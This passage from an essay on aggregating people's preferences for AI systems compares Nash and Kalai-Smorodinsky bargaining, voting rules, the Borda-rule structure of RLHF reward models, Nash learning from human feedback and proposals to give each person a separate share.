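Critics of the independence condition think that options can matter even when nobody chooses them. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report, the game theorists Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a person's best possible result affects what she can reasonably aspire to. Plan X raises the highest utility Ann can hope for from 0.9 to 1. She might say that giving up her claim to X is a concession and that Ben should make one in return, but under Nash's rule her concession makes no difference to the outcome.

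Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution by keeping efficiency, symmetry and invariance to rescaling but replacing independence with monotonicity. Suppose the options change so that, for any utility Ann might receive, the most Ben could get is at least as high as before, while Ann's best possible result stays the same. Monotonicity requires that Ben does not end up with less.

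Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose Z were worth 0.75 to both people instead of 0.9 and 0.2. Nash's rule would then pick Z. Now suppose the AI discovers a way to carry out X that still gives Ann 1 but also gives Ben 0.7. Ben's prospects have improved, but Nash's rule switches to the new version of X, and his utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

The only solution that meets Kalai and Smorodinsky's conditions gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the case just described, Ben's utility would rise from 0.75 to about 0.77. In the original example, each person could gain at most 1, so the AI chooses the lottery that gives Ann and Ben the same utility. Setting 0.9*q* equal to 1 − 0.8*q* gives a probability of 10/17 for Z, and each person gets 9/17, or about 0.53. If we multiply Ann's numbers by 10, the most she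 could gain becomes 10 and the same lottery gives her 90/17. This is still 9/17 of her maximum, so the AI's choice doesn't change.

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum (Z) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| Nash (62.5% Z, 37.5% Y) | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.0625 | 0.281 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (58.8% Z, 41.2% Y) | 0.529 | 0.529 | 1.059 | 0.280 |

No rule can have all the attractive properties. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among solutions that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and invariance, Nash's is the only independent one and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only monotonic one. Removing X from the example leaves Nash's lottery unchanged. But it lowers Ann's best result to 0.9, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to 0.5 for Ann and about 0.56 for Ben, even though neither lottery gave X any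 chance.

Both failures could cause trouble for an AI that keeps discovering new plans. Under Nash's rule, Ben may have reason to hope that the AI overlooks a plan that would be good for him. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ann may have reason to suggest extravagant plans that nobody will carry out, because they raise the standard against which the AI measures her share. The second problem seems more serious, since it is easier to invent a plan that is wonderful for oneself than to keep an AI from noticing one. But the plan has to be feasible and leave Ben no worse off than the fallback, which limits what Ann can achieve this way.

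Plan W, which Ben would hate, changed the outcome under the 0-to-1 scale, but it doesn't affect either solution. W leaves Ben worse off than the fallback, so it can't be part of a deal and neither calculation uses it. This depends on the choice of fallback. If W were the fallback, Nash's rule would pick Z and leave Ben with 0.2.

With three or more people, equal fractions can be wasteful. Suppose Ann and Ben have to share a day of the AI's time, and a third person, Cleo, wants a file that the AI can send her without using any of that time. Equal fractions would give Ann and Ben half a day each and Cleo a 50 per cent chance of getting her file. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the solution to larger groups and avoids this waste. The AI first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, so Cleo gets her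 file for certain.

### Where the largest sum and the best worst case agree

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the egalitarian criterion on a particular scale. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, has pointed out that Nash's solution is related to both the egalitarian and the utilitarian criterion. Suppose we have settled how much each person counts and the zero point of each person's utility scale, but not its unit. If some available outcome gives everyone more than zero, we can always choose units so that the same outcome has both the largest sum of utilities and the highest minimum utility, and that outcome is Nash's solution.

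Utility is measured in the units from Nash's proof, in which each person gets 1 at the solution. No available point has a total above 2, so (1, 1) has the largest sum. It also gives the worse-off person as much as possible, because giving that person more than 1 would mean giving both people more than 1, and the total would exceed 2.

In these units Ann's weight is 16/9 and Ben's is 2, a ratio of 8/9. At this ratio Y, Z and every lottery between them have the same weighted total, so the AI can't use the sum alone to choose Nash's lottery over the others. The egalitarian criterion selects Nash's lottery because only that lottery gives both people 1. At any other ratio the two criteria select different outcomes.

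Garrabrant's general argument starts from the fact that maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. Rescaling someone's utility only adds a constant to that sum, so everyone's utility can be set to 1 at the solution without changing where the maximum is. Near 1, the logarithm of a number changes at the same rate as the number itself. So if any move away from the solution increased the ordinary sum, a small enough step in that direction would also increase the sum of the logarithms, and the solution would not have been the maximum. If people count unequally, the same argument works with weighted averages in place of the sums.

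He originally made a stronger claim, but corrected it after a reader asked whether Nash's was the only outcome with this property. With three people, other outcomes can have it too. Suppose Ann and Ben each get utility equal to the fraction of the AI's day they receive, but we measure Cleo's utility in such large units that her file is worth only 0.01. Cleo is then the worst off under any division that gives Ann and Ben at least 0.01 each, and the AI can do nothing more for her. The total is 1.01 however the day is divided. A 90/10 split between Ann and Ben therefore has both the largest sum and the highest minimum utility, but Nash's rule would split the day evenly.

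The outcome is unique if we also require everyone to end up with the same utility. Suppose that everyone gets 1 and that no alternative has a higher average. The average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so no alternative has a higher average logarithm either, and the outcome is Nash's solution. Garrabrant left open whether it would be enough to raise the next-worst-off person whenever the worst-off can't gain any more.

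This result makes Nash's rule attractive to someone who likes both criteria and has no independent way to compare people's utilities. But it doesn't show that Ann's gain of 0.5625 and Ben's gain of 0.5 are equally valuable, because we chose the units to make them equal, and Nash's rule doesn't use any evidence about who has more at stake. Garrabrant thinks the rule might be worth using for fairness even if we could compare utilities, but a utilitarian would disagree.

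### What people regard as a good compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to maximizing the sum or the product of the groups' benefits. Each version of the experiment had 102 participants, all adults in the United States recruited online. They imagined that their local health department wanted opinions on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a product about 13 times as large. Other scenarios were about waiting times, travel times or years of life.

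Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area showed the sum, a three-dimensional chart with a box whose volume showed the product, or both.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Bar chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
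| Three-dimensional chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 33 per cent in each column. The product won by a wide margin in every column, even among people who saw only the chart designed to display the sum. It also did better than two other rules, one that maximised the worst-off group's result and one that subtracted a penalty for inequality from the sum.

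The last column is a reason for caution, because without charts, fewer than half of the answers matched the option that was best by both rules. Many people probably struggled with the raw numbers. The experiment also can't distinguish a preference for the product from a belief that the first $50 matters more to people than the next $50. A utilitarian who believes this could choose the same options by adding up how much the savings matter to people. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms.

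The product also depends on the starting point from which people measure gains. If every group already had $100 in savings and participants counted it, the unequal proposal would have the larger product. So the results support the product only if participants used the starting point the experimenters assumed. Participants also knew exactly what each group would receive, which an AI rarely does.

Moore and colleagues also checked how often the sum and the product give different results in existing data. The two rules differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday dilemmas in which several values conflict, and in 89 of 12,600 cases from data on how self-driving cars should choose between potential victims. These figures are rough because they depend on how one turns the data into utilities. The two rules usually seem to agree when the choice is between a few fixed options,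 but they probably differ more often when lotteries are available, as for Ann and Ben.

### Preferring a lottery to everything in it

The main theoretical objection to Nash's rule is that an AI following it can rank a lottery above every plan the lottery could lead to, which an expected-utility maximiser would never do. The product is 0.281 for Nash's lottery, but 0.18 for Z and 0 for Y, its two possible outcomes. Diamond's coin toss raises the same problem.

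By the product, Z is better than Y. Suppose the AI replaces each plan with a lottery that has a 62.5 per cent chance of Z and a 37.5 per cent chance of the original plan. Z's product is still 0.18, but Y becomes Nash's lottery, with a product of 0.281. The AI now ranks Y's lottery above Z, although it mixed the same thing into both plans. It therefore violates the independence axiom, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. This axiom is unrelated to Nash's independence condition.

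This can leave both Ann and Ben worse off. Suppose the AI has drawn the lottery but not yet carried out the result, and can draw again at a loss of 0.05 to each of them. The product of their gains is 0.18 if the first draw came up Z, and 0 if it came up Y. A new draw gives Ann an expected 0.5125 and Ben 0.45 after the loss, with a product of about 0.231. An AI that applies the rule afresh will therefore draw again whatever the first result was, so before the first draw, both people can expect 0.05 less than if the AI were going to accept its result. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that a family of rules can lead to sequences of choices like this, which lower everyone's expected well-being. These rules adjust each person's expected well-being to give priority to the worse off, and then add up the results. Nash's rule has the same form,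 because it in effect adds up the logarithms of expected gains.

Defenders reply that Nash's rule selects a deal for a group and doesn't describe anybody's preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that, strictly speaking, the independence axiom applies only to preferences. They add that the rule violates a natural version of the axiom for choices. They don't count this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximising expected utility must violate some axiom. If Ann and Ben have agreed on the lottery, the AI should draw once and carry out the result, because drawing again would break the agreement.

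Garrabrant goes further and rejects the independence axiom for groups. His alternative, geometric rationality, ranks lotteries by the geometric average of people's expected utilities, which involves multiplying them. In his example, a wife wants to move to Atlanta and her husband wants to move to Boston. His preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But he has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for her. They agree to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't. This violates independence, because the chance of California reverses their choice between the other two cities.

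If the offer falls through, someone trying to exploit the couple could offer to sell them a switch from Atlanta to Boston, which they would have chosen if California had never been an option. They would refuse, because the husband has already had his chance of California and Atlanta was part of the deal. *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that giving up the axiom doesn't make an agent exploitable. In both this example and the repeated draw, the group avoids losses only if it remembers what might have happened and sticks to its original plan. The husband may not want to stick to it once he has no job in California and has to move to Atlanta.

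Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, is not persuaded that fairness justifies breaking the axioms. His objection also applies to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He argues that a coin toss appeals to us for reasons unrelated to the merits of the lottery itself. People may enjoy being treated equally in public, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, he asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. He also quotes the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

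Keeping the toss secret removes some of its appeal. But if the alternative is X for certain, Ben still has a reason to want the toss that isn't about procedure, because it gives him a chance of Y. Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about whether an arbitrator should care about this chance for its own sake.

Peitler's own proposal is a bargaining version of relative utilitarianism. It sets each person's utility to 0 at the fallback and 1 at their best available outcome, then maximises the sum. Because it considers only outcomes that leave nobody below the fallback, plan W has no effect on it. But it picks Z, which gives Ben only 0.2, whereas Nash's rule would guarantee him at least 0.5.

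Nash's guarantee is also limited to expected utility, so it doesn't ensure a fair result. The rule gives Ann a fair chance, but she still has a 37.5 per cent chance of ending up with plan Y and no gain at all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor who is torn between two charities and would like to split the money. If the value of a donation is proportional to its size, Nash's rule ranks splitting the money equally with tossing a coin to decide which charity gets all of it. They doubt that people who like to split would be equally happy with the toss.

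### One bargain or many

Nash's rule also gives different answers depending on how many decisions the bargain covers. In the earlier two-day example, the AI can give either 3 units of utility to Ann or 1 to Ben on Monday, and either 1 to Ann or 3 to Ben on Tuesday. If the AI treats each day as a separate bargain with a fallback of 0, it tosses a fair coin each day, and each person can expect a total of 2. If a single bargain covers both days, the AI helps Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, and each gets 3.

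Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point with the example of Jenny, who has equal confidence in two moral theories. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a charitable budget on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping local homeless people. The budget matters most under one theory, and the killing matters most under the other. If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which gives both theories an average score of 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers the choices together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters most under it, and both score 9.

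So the bargain should cover as much as possible. But nobody can list every decision an AI will ever face, and any narrower scope is somewhat arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem for Nash's rule and one reason to tentatively prefer a weighted sum. With fixed weights, the AI makes the same choices whether it takes independent decisions together or one at a time. This advantage disappears if it recalculates the weights for each decision. On the 0-to-1 scale, for example, one of Monday's options would be worth 1 to Ann and the other 1 to Ben, so the AI would have no reason to prefer either.

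Ann and Ben could combine the two approaches by bargaining once over the AI's general policy and then having it use fixed weights for individual decisions. Each person's weight would be 1 divided by their gain at Nash's solution. In the two-day example both gain 3, so the weights are equal. The AI would also rarely need lotteries. If it makes many independent decisions for two people, it can reach any point on the Pareto frontier by randomising at most one decision.

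The arrangement works only if the AI keeps to the original deal. Once Ann has her 3 units on Monday evening, she would do better if the AI treated Tuesday as a new bargain. It would then toss a coin, giving Ann an expected total of 3.5 and Ben only 1.5. If Ben foresees this, he has little reason to let her go first. An AI could make the deal safer for him by keeping to the agreed policy, provided that Ann can't change its instructions overnight.

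## Voting rules and training on human feedback

Weighted sums and bargaining solutions both require everyone's utility function. Measuring these functions would mean asking people to choose between gamble after gamble for every response an AI might give, and few people would put up with that. Asking which of two responses they like better is much easier, and a voting rule needs only these answers.

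Rankings also avoid the problem of scale. Rescaling a person's utilities leaves her ranking unchanged, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot depend on the choice of units, as Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia point out in *Policy Aggregation* (2024).

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want feedback that people find natural to give, that engineers can use in training, and that is informative about people's values. Of these three criteria, rankings do worst on the last. Ann and Ben rank their three plans in opposite orders, so a vote between any two plans is tied at one each, no matter how much either of them likes Z.

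### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

- The rule always produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, which is the independence condition that relative utilitarianism gives up.

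He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all three. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers rules that only have to pick a winner.

Majority voting shows where the difficulty lies. In an example from the same paper, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
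| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each vote respects unanimity and independence, but together they go round in a circle. Rules that break the circle use more information, and they disagree about how:

- The Borda rule gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
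- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B.
- Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, which leaves B in first place.

Some voting rules may still be better than others, despite Arrow's theorem. According to Conitzer and colleagues, a rule that avoids dictators and vetoes must generally give up independence. Plan W showed what can go wrong as a result. Designers who train an AI on comparisons also have to decide which other options may influence the result, though they may not realise it.

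### The voting rule inside RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works as follows. A language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people called annotators choose the better of two responses at a time. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*), and train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its original behaviour.

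The scores normally come from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* with probability

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Because the model gives each response a single score for all annotators, it treats disagreement between them as random error around a shared opinion.

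The eighteenth-century voting rule that this procedure follows under ideal conditions is the Borda rule, as Halpern and colleagues prove. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. At the best fit, a slight change in *r*(*y*) can't improve matters, so the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) is zero. That derivative is proportional to the difference between how often *y* actually wins and how often the model predicts that it wins. The two must therefore be equal:

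average over *z* of *P*(*y* beats *z*) = average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

The left side is the Borda score of *y* expressed as a win rate, since a Borda score counts the opponents that a response beats on each person's list. The right side is an increasing function of *r*(*y*), and the function is the same for every response if we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. So a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. The central equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

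The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn independently from one pool of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also assumes that a best fit exists, which is not the case if, for example, one response wins every comparison. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

Suppose six annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A.

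| | Points from the six | Points from the four | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward, although six of the ten annotators prefer A to everything else. These rewards imply that about 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent of the annotators do. If we delete C, A wins by six votes to four.

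C changes the result because the four annotators place it between B and A, while the six place it below both. The Borda rule in effect treats the number of options between two responses as a measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. That is sometimes reasonable, since the four may really dislike A and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability, and report the classic criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. But C may be in the pool only because the language model happened to write it, in which case its position is weak evidence of how strongly anyone feels about A or B.

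Many developers unintentionally change the rule by replacing the annotators' answers with the majority's answer for each pair before fitting the reward model, treating the minority's answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first. This satisfies the majority, but the rule treats A's 6–4 win over B as equal to B's 10–0 win over C, and the four annotators who put A last no longer have any influence.

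### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several ways, and under the Borda rule the number of versions can affect which answer wins. Suppose the pool contains four copies of A that are so similar that annotators choose between them at random. Each copy gets an average of 15 points against the other three and 12 against B and C, for a total of 27. B gets 4 points against each copy and 10 against C, for a total of 26. A now wins, although nobody's opinion has changed.

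Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to that response than to any other candidate. The four copies of A then share the weight of a single response, and B wins again. The correction provably works if people's choices change gradually as responses do, so that annotators split almost evenly between near-duplicates.

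Making similar responses share weight may fail when people notice small differences between them. In the original example, C could be a slightly clumsier wording of B, since everyone ranks it just below B. Even if B and C share one response's weight, B still beats A because everyone prefers B to C. Engineers must also decide how to measure the distance between responses, which affects how much each one counts.

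### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

The link with the Borda rule guarantees that a response everybody prefers to another gets a higher reward. Real reward models can break this guarantee because they compute every score from the same limited set of parameters and can't adjust one score without changing others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues proved this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. The Bradley-Terry method and a broad family of similar ones can produce a reward that reverses a unanimous preference, depending on the features and annotators. The reward can also contradict the majority, even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking.

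Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single annotator and three responses that differ in two features, which we can call length and accuracy. Suppose she values accuracy twice as much as length. Response *a* is much longer than *b*, and *c* is slightly shorter than *b* but more accurate by the same small amount, so she ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. Suppose also that the weights on the two features can't exceed a fixed overall size. Both comparisons with *a* involve a big difference in length, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on length. It then ranks *b* above *c*, because getting that close comparison wrong barely increases the loss. With several annotators, no explicit limit is needed, because their disagreements penalise large weights in a similar way.

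Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. They also prove that weighted sums of features respect unanimity when the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and are equally far apart, though majority preferences can still lose. These proofs establish that bad cases exist, but not how common they are.

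*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides some evidence from real annotators. Its method lets individual scores deviate from the weighted sum so that they respect unanimous and majority preferences, then searches for feature weights that need few deviations and violate few of these preferences. On a data set that records each annotator's choices separately, the resulting weighted sum had 16 per cent fewer violations than a standard Bradley-Terry fit. Ordinary fitting therefore produces avoidable violations in practice, but most violations remained even with a method designed to prevent them.

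### How much average utility comparisons can lose

A utilitarian might not mind if a method breaks some of these conditions, so long as people are well off on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method could deliver as little as half of the best achievable average.

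They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows her own Bradley-Terry model. If one response is worth *d* more to her than another, she chooses it with probability σ(β*d*), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, a person picks the better response 99 per cent of the time when the difference in utility is 1, but only 62 per cent of the time when it is 0.1.

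These mistakes are useful because people make more of them when they care less. With β = 5, Ann would choose X over Z 62 per cent of the time, and Ben would choose Z over X 73 per cent of the time. In the pooled comparisons, Z beats X about 55 to 45 and beats Y by less than one percentage point. Z has the largest total utility, which we could not tell from their rankings alone. But this works only because the model assumes that Ann and Ben make mistakes equally often when equal amounts are at stake, which gives their preferences the common scale they otherwise lack. If Ben were simply more careful than Ann, he would appear to have more at stake.

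Even then, the comparisons lose much of the information about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose that a fifth of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from B, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B. With β = 5, the pooled comparisons split almost exactly evenly, as if everyone were indifferent. Yet A provides an average utility of 0.2 and B only 0.08, so a method that chose B would deliver less than half the utility of A. The strong preferences count for too little because σ flattens out, so a difference in utility that is ten times as large makes people's choices more consistent, but by less than a factor of ten.

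Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. They then compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the language model directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward model, so that no other way of responding would win more than half of the comparisons against it. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium in a game where two versions of the AI compete to write the response that people prefer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This is different from the Nash bargaining solution, which the method doesn't use.

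| | AI can change freely | AI must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Least possible for any method | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | between about β and a multiple of β² | grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |

The right-hand column is closer to real training. RLHF's distortion there has no limit when the method of choosing pairs matches some responses with each other more often than chance would.

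To prove the limit for Nash learning, suppose it picks a response that gets at least half the votes against the best one. Let *G* be the gains of people who are better off with its response than with the best one, and *D* the losses of those who are worse off, both averaged over the whole population. When β = 5, a gain of *d* raises a person's chance of voting for the response by at most 1.25*d*, and a loss of *d* lowers it by at least 0.49*d*. To get half the votes, the response must satisfy 1.25*G* ≥ 0.49*D*, so *D* is at most about 2.53*G*. The best response's average utility is therefore at most 1.53*G* higher than the chosen one's. Since no utility is below 0, *G* can't exceed the average utility of the chosen response, so the distortion is at most 2.53. For any β, the limit is (β/2) × (*e*^β + 1)/(*e*^β − 1).

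RLHF has no such protection because the response with the highest Borda score can still lose a direct comparison with another response, as B lost to A. Nash learning would choose A in that example. In the 23-person example, where the majorities form a cycle, it would choose a lottery that gives A a 3/11 chance, B 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, only 1/11. No response or other lottery beats this one on average.

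These results make Nash learning the better choice for someone who worries about the worst case and has only one anonymous comparison per person. It can still be unfair, because if six people slightly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, it may choose A every time. The theorems also cover only one prompt with a known list of responses, so they don't show that a language model trained this way will please its users more.

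### Keeping people's answers apart

Collecting more comparisons from each person would solve some of this problem. With only one comparison per person, designers can't tell a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions, to work out how preferences are distributed. Designers could then maximise the sum, the product or any other function of people's utilities.

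Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, label every comparison with the party that made it. They fit a separate reward for each party, assuming that all the rewards depend on a few shared features, so that one party's comparisons help to estimate another's reward. They judge each possible policy by the least favourable rewards that are reasonably consistent with the data, which discourages the AI from choosing responses about which it has little information. They then pick the policy that does best by one of three standards: the sum of rewards, the product of gains, or the reward of the worst-off party, then the next worst-off, and so on.

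Their example resembles the one with Ann and Ben. Half the population gets 1 from A, 0.9 from C and 0 from B, and the other half gets 1 from B, 0.9 from C and 0 from A. If everyone reliably picks what they prefer, every pair of options ties in the pooled comparisons, and an AI that chooses at random gives people an average of only 0.63. With separate rewards, an AI can recognise C as a compromise that gives everyone 0.9.

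Zhong and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and prove how the possible shortfall from the best policy shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee is weaker with more parties. Using separate rewards also brings back the problem of scale, because the size of each party's rewards depends on how consistently that party answers, which affects both the sum and the worst-off standard. The product avoids this problem but needs a zero point for each party. Zhong and colleagues use the party's worst possible response, so a terrible option that nobody would choose can again affect the result. They note that the reward from a reference policy, such as the model's original behaviour, could serve instead.

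Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the weighted sum but limit how much any person or group may lose. They show that if utilities are weighted sums of features, finding the best policy within such limits is a manageable optimisation problem. Suppose Ben must get at least 0.4. The AI would choose Z with 75 per cent probability and Y otherwise, which gives Ann 0.675. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their methods to real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. The limits protect people from the worst effects of a weighted sum, but somebody has to set them, and they are as contestable as the weights.

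### Ranking everything the AI could do

Alamdari and colleagues return to rankings, but have people rank whole policies instead of single responses. A policy determines what the AI does in every situation, possibly by choosing at random, and we can describe it by how often the AI takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies she likes less.

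For Ann and Ben, the shape is a triangle with X, Y and Z at its corners, and every point in it is a lottery. Ann prefers Z to 90 per cent of these lotteries, and Ben prefers it to 20 per cent. These shares equal their utilities for Z on the 0-to-1 scale. Ranking all the lotteries therefore gives information about the strength of their preferences that ranking only the three plans did not. The Borda rule adds the two shares and picks Z, as relative utilitarianism does.

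A fairer alternative makes the smallest share as large as possible. It picks Z with about 77 per cent probability and Y otherwise, which gives Ann 0.69 and Ben 0.39. Each prefers this lottery to 53 per cent of the others. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are, there is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/*e* (about 37 per cent) of the shape.

Like relative utilitarianism, this method is sensitive to bad options. Adding plan W, which Ben would hate, fills the shape with policies he likes less than the existing ones. He then appears easier to satisfy, and his utility falls from 0.39 to 0.35, a much smaller loss than under relative utilitarianism.

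Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules in a simulation in which an AI monitored five warehouses for people who cared about different ones. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. With one person per warehouse, the index was 0.44 under the rule that maximises the sum of utilities and 0.29 under the rule that maximises the lowest utility, but only about 0.02 under both the Borda rule and the rule that maximises the smallest share. The first two rules depend on the scales of people's utilities, which the simulation set arbitrarily. The test therefore shows the benefit of ignoring meaningless scales, but not what is lost by ignoring scales when one person really has more at stake. The simulation had 243 possible situations, and measuring volumes for a language model would be vastly harder.

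### Different answers for different groups

A guarantee about average utility can hold even when one group does badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning so that its guarantee holds for many groups at once. If the groups don't overlap, engineers can run Nash learning on each group separately. But someone may belong to several groups and still receive only one response, and running it separately on every combination of groups would leave too little data for each.

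Brodkey and colleagues' method learns a single policy whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. Within each group, no fixed response or lottery wins many more comparisons than it loses against the policy. They prove that, with enough data, every group's distortion, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group, stays within the limit that Nash learning achieves for the population as a whole. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is large if any group is very small. When nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response and the AI is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so almost no utility is lost.

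A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure the result. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. Both figures are modest, which suggests that typical losses may be much smaller than the worst-case theorems allow, though choosing between coffees is not a demanding test. The improvement also depends on giving different people different things, which an AI can do when it recommends a coffee or answers a private question, but not when Ann and Ben must share one plan.

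## Separate shares instead of one shared objective

Weighted sums, bargaining solutions and voting rules all turn several people's preferences into a single choice. Ann and Ben can't avoid this if the AI must carry out one plan for both of them. But people who want different things can often have them separately. If Ann wants a garden and Ben wants a workshop, each can have a plot of land, and nobody has to compare how much the garden means to Ann with how much the workshop means to Ben.

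Giving each person a separate share works if Ann's utility depends only on what happens in her share and Ben's only on what happens in his. Once the boundaries are fixed, the AI can do its best for each person within that person's share. It never has to trade one person's gain against another's, so the scale of their utilities makes no difference. A majority also can't outvote anyone about their own share. Proposals differ in whether they divide resources, the roles that AI systems play, or the AI systems themselves.

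### A private world for each person

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, applies the idea to an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. She suggests that a reasonable way of combining people's values should do at least as well as building each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they wish. People who agree on a common utopia could share one. The AI could also create new people to live in these utopias, so nobody would have to live alone. Kosoy offers this as an easily pictured lower bound and thinks better outcomes may be possible.

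Kosoy thinks most people care little about what happens far away from them, so a world designed for one person is close to the best that person could hope for. The arrangement also protects minorities. If most people were disgusted by gay sex and wanted it not to happen anywhere, an AI that maximised the sum of utilities might prevent it everywhere. Kosoy would rather accept things she disapproves of happening far away than let other people control her life.

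However, some desires can't be satisfied in isolation. Many people spend much of their lives competing for status, and only a few can be at the top of the same group. The AI could create people for Ben to outrank, but that won't satisfy him if he wants his old classmates to admire him.

### Money and the initial shares

One reply to Kosoy is that money already serves this purpose. People with money and secure property can each buy what they want, and trade with each other, without agreeing on a common objective.

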